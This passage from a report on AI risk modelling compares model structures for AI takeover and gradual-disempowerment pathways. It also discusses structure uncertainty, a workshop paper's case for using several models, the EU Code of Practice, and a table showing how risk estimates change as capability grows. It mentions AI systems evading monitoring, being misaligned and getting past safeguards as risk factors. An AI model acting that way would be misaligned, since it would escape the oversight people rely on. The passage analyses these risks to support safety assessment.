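| One general ability (20%) | Self-reinforcing (30%) | 0.1 | 44.0% |

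The weighted average is 21.6%. Mistakenly treating the two pathways as competing models and weighting them equally would give 11.3%, less than the 17% risk from gradual disempowerment alone.

The weights in the table treat the two disputes as unrelated, but the more dangerous models may be right or wrong together. For instance, both are more plausible if people are slow to notice what AI systems can do. Suppose that one general ability is the right model only if disempowerment is also self-reinforcing. The average barely changes, at 21.2%, so a report that gave only the average would miss two larger changes. The chance that the risk is 44% doubles from 10% to 20%, and the chance that it is only 5.9% rises from 40% to 50%.

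If the analysts think that a fifth of the total risk comes from pathways nobody has listed, adding a reserve for those pathways raises the average from 21.6% to 27%. Nuclear engineers can base such a reserve on near misses that their models left out. AI has no comparable record, so the size of the reserve is a judgement.

Different observations would distinguish the rival models in each pathway. For takeover, researchers could check whether AI systems that become good at one dangerous skill, such as evading monitoring, become good at the others at the same time. For gradual disempowerment, they could record how often organizations take a task back from AI after poor results. If this becomes rarer as AI use spreads, even when the results are equally poor, that would be evidence for the self-reinforcing model.

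The two pathways may also need different kinds of model. A takeover can be a chain of steps, much like a cyberattack. Self-reinforcing disempowerment is a loop in which losing skills leads people to delegate more, which erodes their skills further. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so analysts would have to repeat the network for each time period or simulate many people and organizations that respond to one another. Analysts also cannot use a world without AI as the baseline, as the cyber models do, because loss of control over AI cannot occur in such a world.

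### The workshop's case for several models

In their September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among specialists in AI risk modelling that the field should expect many models rather than a single unified one, partly because different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether a system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is precise near that threshold, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that accurately describes how each safeguard works.

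The other reason to compare models is structure uncertainty. If models with different assumptions give different results, the comparison shows which assumptions matter most. The models may also give different estimates of a risk's size but rank the possible safeguards in the same order. That shared ranking can be enough to choose a safeguard, but not to decide whether the risk is below a fixed limit.

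Jackson and colleagues also warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover few scenarios. The concern is reasonable, but a model that omits scenarios gives a lower bound only if it does not overestimate the risk from those it includes. The nine cyber models leave out new defences that companies might adopt in response to AI, which could make their estimates too high. Their totals could therefore be too high or too low.

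The most immediate objection to using several models is the work involved. The ransomware model has ten uncertain quantities. With five levels of AI capability, each expert makes up to 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason, and goes through them twice. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part. Dependence adds to the work, since going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs that might be correlated from ten to 45. However, a rival structure does not always need a new set of estimates. In the five-step example, both structures use the same success rates, and the only extra number is the weight.

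The workshop participants also doubted that sparse data can support more complex models, which may look more accurate than they are. That is a good argument against adding detail to each model, but not against comparing simple ones. When two rough models disagree by a factor of ten, reporting both results shows the uncertainty better than reporting a narrow range from one elaborate model.

The lack of outcomes to check the models against is a harder problem. Engineers can compare a flood model with flood records, but no AI catastrophe has occurred and near misses are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues mention weather and climate research as precedents for Bayesian model averaging, but averaging and stacking both set their weights using data that AI risk analysts do not have. Experiments can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers with a task.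 Analysts can also test a model's stability by checking whether the same inputs remain most important when different experts supply the numbers, although a wrong model can also pass this test.

### What the EU Code asks for

Developers of the most advanced AI models who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to both model and estimate systemic risks. These include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The Code, as quoted by Chin, defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk from an AI model might materialise. It calls for state-of-the-art methods but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define them.

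A developer could meet this definition by describing one structure for each pathway. Regulators would learn more if the developer also described the most credible alternative and explained what evidence favours one over the other. The explanation matters even when both structures produce the same result.

### The same conclusion for a different reason

Two assessors may agree that an AI system poses a low risk of catastrophe but disagree about why. One might credit alignment training and safeguards, while the other thinks the system is not yet capable enough to cause one.

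The reason matters because capabilities are growing. Suppose that a catastrophe requires an AI system to be capable enough, to be misaligned and to get past its safeguards. In the table, two invented accounts agree on today's risk, and each probability assumes that the conditions to its left hold:

| Main reason the risk is low | Capable enough | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk today | Risk once capability is certain |
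|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and safeguards | 100% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Limited capability | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |

Moving to a more capable system increases the risk a hundredfold if the risk was low because of limited capability, but does not increase it if the risk was low because of alignment and safeguards.
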